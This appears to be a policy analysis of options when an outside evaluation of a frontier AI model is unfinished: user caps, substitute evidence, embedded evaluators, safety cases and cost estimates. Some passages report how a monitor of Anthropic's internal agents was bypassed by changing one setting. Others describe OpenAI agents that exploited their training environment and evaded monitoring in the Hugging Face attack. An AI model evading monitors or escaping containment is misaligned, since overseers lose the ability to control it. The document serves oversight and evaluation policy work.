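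A user cap also excludes people who would benefit from the model. OpenAI warned that a process like the one for GPT-5.6 would keep useful tools from developers, businesses, cybersecurity professionals and international partners, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Admitting defenders first reduces this problem, but small hospitals and foreign utilities may find it harder to get on the list than large American security firms.

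### Who chooses the customers

If a developer caps the number of users, someone has to decide who gets access. Altman told staff that during the GPT-5.6 preview the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He said publicly that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like the government "picking the customers".

Kundu (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that it was unclear which criteria the administration used. An official could therefore have rejected a company for its politics, and the company would have had little basis to complain. Even without bias, officials may approve the contractors they already know.

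If the developer chooses who gets access, it will tend to favor its largest customers, or ones that do not compete with it. A better arrangement would let the regulator set the number of users and publish the entry conditions, such as verified identity, adequate security and a stated purpose. The developer would choose among the applicants that met them, and a rejected applicant could ask for a review. Officials would need to see individual names only for the most dangerous features.

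Limits on computing power leave less room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project points out that a percentage limit applies equally to every frontier company, and that an official who ignored a violation would be easier to catch than one who made a biased judgement about risk.

### Whether caps favour the leading companies

Applying the same percentage limit to every company can still protect the leader. If companies may use 5% of their computing power for capabilities research, one with 1 million chips can use 50,000 and one with 200,000 can use 10,000. The smaller company can no longer catch up by putting most of its chips into research for a year. It may also have too few customers to use the 70% allotted to serving them.

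*AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post about how to enforce a pause, describes two ways to cap AI capabilities. Governments could freeze each company at its current level, or let the others catch up with the leader and stop there. Freezing each company preserves the leader's advantage. Letting the rest catch up is fairer, but it would leave more companies with dangerous models and give more work to evaluators who are already short of time.

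Critics often suspect that this is why leading companies ask for regulation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking to capture its regulators through fear-mongering. UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation, because companies usually gain such influence over years and behind closed doors, while the debate over AI regulation is public and most people are wary of the industry.

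The design of the cap matters more than its proposer's motive. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so small firms would avoid its costs until they approached the frontier. A computing cap could similarly exempt each company's first 50,000 chips, so that small companies could continue their research while the largest cut theirs. For a cap on evaluations, the regulator could allow each company only one model in the queue at a time, so that the leading companies couldn't book every place.

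## Relying on earlier, smaller or continuous evaluation

A developer may argue that it already has enough evidence to go ahead, instead of capping users or computing power until evaluators finish. It can cite its own tests, a shortened outside test aimed at the worst risks, results from an earlier version or a similar model, or the findings of outsiders who followed the model through training.

Outside evaluators with continuous access can show the most, provided they also test the finished model, because they see how the company trains, uses and monitors it. A short outside test of the finished model comes second. It is direct and independent but covers little. The developer's own tests come third. They are direct and usually broader, but nobody independent has checked them. Results from an earlier version or a similar model rank last, because someone still has to guess how the finished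 model differs.

Apart from the EU Code's "similarly safe" exception, substitute evidence does not remove the duty to evaluate. It mostly helps a developer get a waiver or justify a limited release.

### The developer's own tests

A developer's own result is sound evidence if its staff tried as hard as a determined attacker would, the test can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and the developer reports bad results as fully as good ones. AISI's finding on Opus 5's cyber skills showed that a developer's own result can mislead even without bad faith.

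Another example is Anthropic's regular risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed. In May 2026, METR (2026) thought the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording. METR also thought the argument did not account for the chance that AI could speed up research substantially at an earlier stage.

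The next report, in August, had a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but its readers could not tell how close Anthropic was to the threshold of two.

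METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

A developer's own tests are therefore most useful when the result is far from any threshold. If Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.2, a moderate error would not have changed the conclusion.

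### A shortened outside test

METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September is an example of a short evaluation. METR had 10 business days of access and used five tasks, all chosen to show how the model might affect AI research (METR, 2026). METR stated that it had not checked whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not assessed its alignment. A developer could cite such a test as evidence about AI research, but it would be wrong to cite it as evidence about biological weapons.

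The evaluator has to choose the worst risks before seeing any results and allow enough attempts at each task. Suppose a model gets half the answers right on a biology test. With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With 50 questions, it is about 14, which may be too wide to show whether the model is above or below a threshold.

Short tests are much worse at finding rare behaviour. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its past cyber tests occurred in about one of every 23,500 runs. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of catching at least one. As a rule of thumb, if *n* runs produce no incidents, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 1,000 runs without an incident, the rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million tasks.

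Picking a few revealing tasks is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tracks are becoming harder to measure.

### Earlier versions and similar models

Results from an earlier version, or checkpoint, are useful if the developer can establish how much, at most, the model has changed since. OpenAI could not easily do this for GPT-4 in 2023. The team that later became METR tested early versions for the ability to act and spread on their own and found them ineffective at it, but never had the final version. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the final model could work with more text at once (a longer context) and was better at solving problems. Both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions.

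A developer can allow for such changes by adding a margin to the earlier score. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous at a score of 60, and a checkpoint scored 45, give or take 5. If the company's past models gained between 4 and 12 points from that stage to release, the finished model could score as high as 45 + 5 + 12 = 62, so the earlier result does not rule out a dangerous score. If no past model had gained more than 6 points, the highest expected score would be 56, which is below the threshold. But past gains are a poor guide when the developer has added something new, such as a web browser. A quick retest of the most revealing tasks on the finished model would show whether the estimate was roughly right.

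A developer that relies on an earlier evaluation of a similar model has to show that none of the differences between the two models affects the risk. Models can match on one measure and still differ greatly in ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, for example, match on perplexity. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR listed similarity to earlier generations as one of seven categories of public evidence, alongside test results and the behaviour of models already in use. Similarity is reasonable as one kind of evidence among several, but on its own it would be a weak reason to skip a test, particularly after several generations of small changes.

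### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model over a remote connection and see little of the company that developed it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing evaluators inside the company, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's.

Two trials preceded the paper. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw was far from obvious to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

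The second trial was less successful, and showed that working on site is of limited use without the right access and enough people. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or directly view the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

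Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The company should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the evaluator. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluators would disclose whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions.

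A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. Evaluators' serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually the most serious would also go to government. The company would still decide whether to release the model. A developer that wants continuous evaluation to replace a finished test could promise not to release a model while such a concern remains unresolved.

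### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

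METR's other work for Anthropic that autumn had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report. A longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

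| METR's work | Access | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Opus 5.5, published 22 September | 10 business days with the model, five tasks | Could review and edit the text |
| Review of misalignment risks, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Study of research speed, published 5 November | 11 weeks, internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
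| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, ongoing | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may question in public |

The November study shows the benefit of deeper access. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The data included three recent models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. Evaluators who see each model only at release would have had the same gap in their data.

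The estimate is rough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also changed its mind several times about what might slow further progress as it received more detailed information, so a shorter study could have reached a different conclusion.

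Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a serious reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledges.

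The study also would not help a company whose biology test is unfinished. Anthropic's biology evaluator, SecureBio, is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In October, SecureBio was reviewing a chapter of the August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

### What a short audit can conclude

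In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for leading models. At the low end of the scale, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, uses more confidential information and covers the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

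A three-week audit at level 1 could therefore support a claim about how a particular model version behaved under stated conditions, but it could not establish that the company had told the auditor everything or that its staff use the model safely.

Even a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For example, if auditors tested a model without internet access, their finding would expire when the developer gave the model a browser. This rule would make older results much safer to reuse.

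To increase the number of auditors, they suggest accrediting auditors, with endorsements for particular specialties, and legally protecting those who act in good faith and follow best practice. Organisations that lack some of the necessary skills could subcontract or form consortia. Governments could increase demand by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy. A new body would oversee the auditors, as an American board has done for accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

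These measures would make it easier for people who are already skilled to enter the market, but would take longer to produce biologists with security clearances. Charnock and colleagues also expect that evaluators may have to move staff from pre-release testing to embedded work. At first, continuous evaluation could therefore lengthen the queue for the tests it is supposed to replace.

### Safety cases before training continues

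In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing a training run. Today, developers usually continue unless they have a reason to stop.

The main claim might be that four more weeks of training will not cause serious harm. To support this, the developer could claim that the model cannot break out of its training environment and that a monitor would catch it if it tried. If an unfinished test leaves one of these supporting claims without evidence, the developer can strengthen the other, for instance by adding human reviewers, or stop training.

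Such arguments often depend on safeguards failing independently. If the environment fails to contain 5% of escape attempts, the monitor misses 10%, and the two failures are unrelated, 0.5% of attempts succeed unnoticed. If the skill that defeats the environment also defeats the monitor, the figure could be close to 5%. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents both exploited a flaw in their environment and evaded its monitoring.

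A safety case for training also concerns a model that does not exist yet, so it relies partly on forecasts. The developer can rely less on them by writing the case for only a short stretch of training, then testing a checkpoint before going further.

Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open when it handed over the work. An AI developer could do much the same by marking an unfinished test "further work required" and carrying on. To prevent that, the outside reviewer has to be able to reject the case.

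### Disclosing what is missing

A developer that relies on substitute evidence should make it easy to see where that evidence falls short of the required evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, which includes how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. This matters because a worrying result that arrives the evening before release is unlikely to change the release decision.

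The checklist also has items for the exact version tested, the safeguards active during the test, the results that would have shown the model to be dangerous or safe, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. It has no item for tests the developer planned but did not finish, so a company could complete it without mentioning the missing evaluation.

An adequate notice could be short. It might state that an outside evaluator had eight working days and finished 70 of 120 planned biology tasks, and that the company then trained the model for two more weeks before release. It would add that the company spent two days on the results, that the evaluator disagreed with the company's view of the risk, and that the remaining tasks will be complete by a given date. The company should also say which result would make it restrict the model.

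McCaslin and colleagues suggest omitting details that could help an attacker from the public report, giving them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

### Independence and the cheapest substitute

People who work inside a company every day may come to see its decisions as the company does. Experts quoted by Reuters also worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. METR's finances offer some protection, since it is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic also thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

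Bank supervision shows that money is only part of the problem. American examiners have long worked inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to investigate its own failures in the years before the financial crisis. He found a culture in which supervisors deferred to the banks, and one employee told him that the deference had set in within three weeks of starting the job.

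METR's reviews of the February and August reports show that it has so far been willing to contradict its host. The reviews are good evidence about what METR publishes, but they can't show whether evaluators avoided some questions out of politeness. It would help to rotate staff and to require a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed, like the year that American law imposes on some senior bank examiners. The strongest protection would be for a regulator to choose the evaluator.

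Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that he would treat their findings as those of a pilot. A company that cites its embedded evaluators should at least disclose which areas they had no time to examine.

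Companies will probably choose whichever substitute costs least if every kind of evidence counts equally, which is another objection to allowing substitutes. Old checkpoint results cost nothing, while a new outside test costs money and may produce unfavorable results. According to WPXI, Amodei's outline for a law would require both outside testing and embedded evaluators. This partly avoids the problem, because a company could not offer embedded evaluators in place of outside testing.

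A regulator that does accept substitutes can allow a wider release when the evidence is stronger. A developer with only checkpoint results might be limited to a few dozen vetted customers until the full evaluation is complete, while one with a short outside test of the finished model could admit several thousand. A developer that relied on the free checkpoint results would then lose most of its early sales, and paying for the outside test might well cost less.

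## One unfinished evaluation worked through each option

Suppose a developer is ready to offer a new model through its own servers, but an outside evaluator needs six more weeks to finish a required test. The evaluator is looking for a dangerous flaw, such as a way around the safeguards that would let criminals use the model to attack power grids. The developer can wait, release the model under a waiver, add safeguards, admit only some customers, or rely on other evidence. Roughly estimating what each option would cost in dollars shows which facts the choice depends on. All the dollar figures and probabilities for this developer are invented.

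### When waiting is cheaper

Each week of delay costs $50 million, so six weeks cost $300 million. If the developer releases the model now and it has the flaw, criminals will do $50 billion of harm before the evaluation would have finished. The evaluation catches the flaw 60% of the time, in which case the developer repairs the model before release. If the evaluation misses the flaw, the same harm follows six weeks later.

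Let *p* be the chance that the model has the flaw. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of releasing now is

50,000 × *p*.

The expected cost of waiting is the delay plus the harm from flaws that the evaluation misses:

300 + 0.4 × 50,000 × *p*.

Waiting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > 300 / (0.6 × 50,000) = 1%.

If the chance of a flaw is 2%, releasing now costs $1 billion on average and waiting costs $700 million. If the chance is 0.5%, releasing now costs $250 million and waiting costs $400 million. The harm figure covers only the six weeks because the developer can switch off a hosted model as soon as the evaluator finds the flaw.

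False alarms have little effect on the break-even chance, much less than the other inputs. If the evaluator wrongly flagged one safe model in ten, and each false alarm added four more weeks of delay, the break-even chance would rise only to about 1.07%.

| Change to one input | Break-even chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Delay costs $100 million a week | 2% |
| The evaluation needs only three more weeks | 0.5% |
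| The flaw would cause $5 billion of harm | 10% |
| The flaw would cause $500 billion of harm | 0.1% |
| The evaluation catches 90% of flaws | 0.67% |
| The evaluation catches 20% of flaws | 3% |

The harm is usually the hardest of these to estimate, and two experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100. A developer knows roughly what a week's delay costs it, though outsiders may not. Scripps News, for example, quotes Amodei on "costly delays" at Anthropic without giving a figure. The harm that waiting prevents also depends on competitors. If a rival's model would enable half of the same attacks anyway, waiting prevents only half the harm, and the break-even chance doubles to 2%.

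### A company that bears only part of the harm

The developer may pay for only a small part of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it bears 10% of the harm and the whole cost of delay, its break-even chance is 300 / (0.6 × 5,000) = 10%. When the chance is between 1% and 10%, releasing is cheaper than waiting for the developer but more expensive overall.

At a 2% chance, for example, waiting prevents $600 million of expected harm at a cost of $300 million. The developer would bear only $60 million of that harm itself, so it loses $240 million by waiting. A penalty would have to cost it more than that to change its decision, and the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

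Stricter liability helps only up to a point. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that the harm may be too large for a company or its insurer to cover. If this developer is worth $20 billion and has no insurance, it cannot lose more than that, so its own break-even chance cannot fall below 2.5%.

A company can also be too cautious. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares ways of releasing a model that both attackers and defenders could use. It notes that a company may restrict a model more than the public would want if it profits from restricted access but ignores what excluded defenders lose. In the example, the developer's break-even chance matches the public's only if the developer bears the same share of the harm as of the cost of delay.

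### Releasing to some of the users

The developer could serve a share *f* of its users during the six weeks. If the benefit and the harm both grow in proportion to *f*, the expected cost is

*f* × (cost of releasing now) + (1 − *f*) × (cost of waiting).

This is a weighted average of the cost of waiting and the cost of a full release, so a cap is never cheaper than the cheaper of those two options. At a 2% chance of a flaw, serving 10% of users costs $730 million, which is more than waiting costs. At a 0.5% chance, it costs $385 million, which is more than a full release costs.

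*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption when it multiplies the expected harm from public access by a fixed factor for each type of release. In its cyber example, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The paper describes its inputs as illustrative and treats the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, because it has no evidence that existing vetting schemes achieve it.

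A cap can still limit the loss from a wrong estimate. If the developer cannot tell whether the chance is 0.5% or 2%, a full release could cost $300 million more than the best choice (if the chance is 2%), and waiting could cost $150 million more (if it is 0.5%). Serving a third of users would cost $100 million more than the best choice in either case.

A cap lowers the expected cost only if benefit and risk don't both grow in proportion to the number of users, for instance because the first users bring a larger share of the benefit than of the risk. Suppose vetted security teams make up 5% of users and account for 40% of the benefit of early access but 2% of the risk. At a 2% chance of a flaw, serving them first reduces the cost of delay from $300 million to $180 million and adds $12 million of expected harm. The total is $592 million, compared with $700 million for waiting. This cap has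 a lower expected cost than either waiting or releasing to everyone whenever the chance of a flaw is between about 0.6% and 20%.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between an attacker who exploits software vulnerabilities and a defender who patches them. Giving the defender a new model first usually beat both releasing it publicly and withholding it from everyone. For Mythos Preview, the early version that Anthropic gave to partners, this head start reduced attacks by about 23% compared with a public release. The result is plausible, but the capability estimates came from an AI model playing five security experts, and the best length for the head start was either 12 or 24 weeks, depending on the number of vulnerabilities.

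A six-week head start may be too short for defenders to benefit much. In Commey's model, a head start works only if defenders have protection in place before the public release and before attackers obtain a comparable AI model. At his illustrative rates, defenders take about 21 weeks on average to do this and attackers take about a year to find a substitute, so a six-week head start succeeds about 24% of the time. Crediting the security teams with 40% of the benefit may therefore be generous.

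The line also bends if harm grows faster than the number of users, perhaps because incident responders can handle a few attacks but not hundreds at once. If the harm during the six weeks grew with the square of *f*, the best choice at a 2% chance of a flaw would be to serve a quarter of users, at a cost of about $663 million.

A limited release can also reveal problems. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends releasing models gradually, partly because it leaves more time to look for vulnerabilities. If serving 10% of users raised the chance of catching the flaw from 60% to 80%, the expected cost at 2% would fall to $550 million. That increase in detection is optimistic for a flaw that only criminals would look for.

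### Safeguards and other evidence

If extra safeguards prevent 80% of the harm and cost $60 million in staff time and blocked legitimate work, releasing the model with them has an expected cost of $260 million at a 2% chance of a flaw. Waiting as well would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 5%. But untested safeguards might prevent only 20% of the harm, in which case the expected cost of release would be $860 million, which is worse than waiting.

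Substitute evidence changes the estimate of *p*. Suppose the developer starts from 2% and runs its own test, which can catch half of all such flaws. If the test finds none, the estimate falls to about 1%. If the test can catch only a tenth of them, the same result lowers the estimate only to 1.8%.

The developer's own test can also make the outside evaluation less useful, because both may look in the same places. If the evaluator would find only 20% of the flaws that the developer missed, the break-even chance rises to 3% and release becomes the better choice. If the evaluator would still find 60% of them, the decision is close to even.

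A shortened outside test can be better than the full one. If the evaluator runs the most revealing tasks first, they might find 45% of flaws in the first two weeks and only another 15% in the remaining four.

| Option | Expected cost at a 0.5% chance of a flaw | Expected cost at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Release now under a waiver | $250 million | $1,000 million |
| Wait six weeks | $400 million | $700 million |
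| Serve a random 10% of users | $385 million | $730 million |
| Serve vetted security teams first | $283 million | $592 million |
| Release with safeguards that prevent 80% of the harm | $110 million | $260 million |
| Release after a two-week test | $238 million | $650 million |

A waiver makes the release lawful but does not reduce the expected harm unless its conditions add safeguards.

### If the developer publishes the weights

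A developer cannot recall published weights, so any harm would continue after the six weeks. If it lasted 48 weeks at $50 billion every six weeks, it would total $400 billion, and the break-even chance would fall to 0.125%.

Supporters of publishing weights can reply that attackers would soon have a similar model anyway. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by AISI that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If an equally dangerous model appears after 24 weeks, publication causes only $200 billion of the harm, and the break-even chance is 0.25%. That is still only a quarter of the break-even chance for a hosted model.

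Offering a hosted version first would avoid much of the harm from delay, but only if the weights stay secure, since a cap on users gives no protection after a leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI tried releasing a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, first, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

### If the model is needed for an urgent security fix

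Now suppose attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in hospital software, causing $500 million of damage a week, and the new model could help fix the vulnerability. The model is waiting in a queue for evaluation. Six weeks of delay would cost $3 billion, which raises the break-even chance to 10%.

An emergency exception could give access only to the people who maintain the software, without a general release. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes an emergency exception as part of a waiting period before companies use new models internally. An auditor could approve early use of one named version of a model solely to respond to a specific incident, and a standards or legislative body would later confirm or revoke the approval.

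The developer should also check whether an existing model could do the same work. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, according to Commey. Its staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines. If an existing model could prevent 80% of the hospital damage, the delay would cost only $100 million a week and the break-even chance would be 2%. The refusals also show that early access may not help defenders if the usual safeguards stay on.

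### If the developer caused the delay

Suppose the evaluation is late because the developer limited the evaluator's requests, and the chance of a flaw is 0.8%. Waiting would prevent $240 million of expected harm but cost $300 million, so releasing the model looks slightly cheaper, no matter who caused the delay.

A regulator that accepted this reasoning would encourage developers to cause delays. If proper access would have cost $5 million, the developer saved $5 million and left the public with $240 million of avoidable expected harm. Delaying this release costs $60 million more than the harm it prevents. But if the developer then gives proper access for its next model, the public gains $235 million. A large fine could have the same effect without delaying the release, although the public would still bear the risk from this model.

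The developer's behaviour may also be evidence about the model. If developers restrict testing 30% of the time when their model has a serious flaw and 10% of the time when it doesn't, a restriction raises the estimated chance of a flaw from 0.8% to about 2.4%. Waiting is then the better option even without considering future releases. This inference is fair only if the restriction was the developer's own choice and the developer had some idea of what the evaluator would find.

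### If the flaw could do harm inside the company

Suppose instead that the flaw makes the model attack other computers on its own, and that internal use would cause $35 billion of the $50 billion of harm. Delaying release would then prevent only the other $15 billion, which raises the break-even chance for that delay to 3.3%.

Stopping internal use for six weeks might cost $30 million a week in slower research, or $180 million in total. That would be worthwhile if the chance of a flaw were above 180 / (0.6 × 35,000), or about 0.9%. At a 2% chance, the developer should stop internal use but could still release the model to customers. This makes sense if most of the danger comes from the model's access to the company's code and passwords. If customers gave the model similar access to their own systems, release would cause more of the harm, and the developer should delay it too.

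The evaluation can also cause harm. If testing a flawed model has a 5% chance of causing the full $50 billion of harm, waiting prevents 55% of the expected harm instead of 60%. The break-even chance for the original example then rises only to about 1.1%.

annawang's proposed wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, would limit internal use to safety testing. It would let the developer continue training the model, so it would not prevent an accident during training.

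### What the calculation leaves out

The probabilities are guesses. In the original example, the right choice changes when the chance of a hidden flaw is somewhere between 0.5% and 2%, and nobody can measure that chance so precisely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that data on rare, severe risks are sparse or absent, and warns that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a numerical threshold.

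A developer can still use the calculation to check whether its uncertainty affects the decision. If experts put the chance of a flaw anywhere between 3% and 10%, waiting is cheaper. If they put it between 0.3% and 3%, the calculation does not settle whether to wait, and the developer needs another reason for its choice, such as the safety margin that the EU Code requires.

It is also difficult to put a dollar value on catastrophic harm. At $10 million a life, $50 billion corresponds to 5,000 deaths. An engineered pandemic that killed 10 million people would count as $100 trillion of harm, and the break-even chance would fall to 1 in 200,000. No evaluation could show that the risk was that low, so the developer would have to wait for almost any test that might help, with no sensible point at which to stop. Human extinction has no agreed dollar value. An average also weighs people's deaths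 against revenue, although those people did not agree to the risk.

If the chance of a flaw is 0.5%, releasing the model is $150 million cheaper than waiting, but a developer with a legal duty to finish the test would still have to finish it unless the law allowed a waiver and the developer obtained one.
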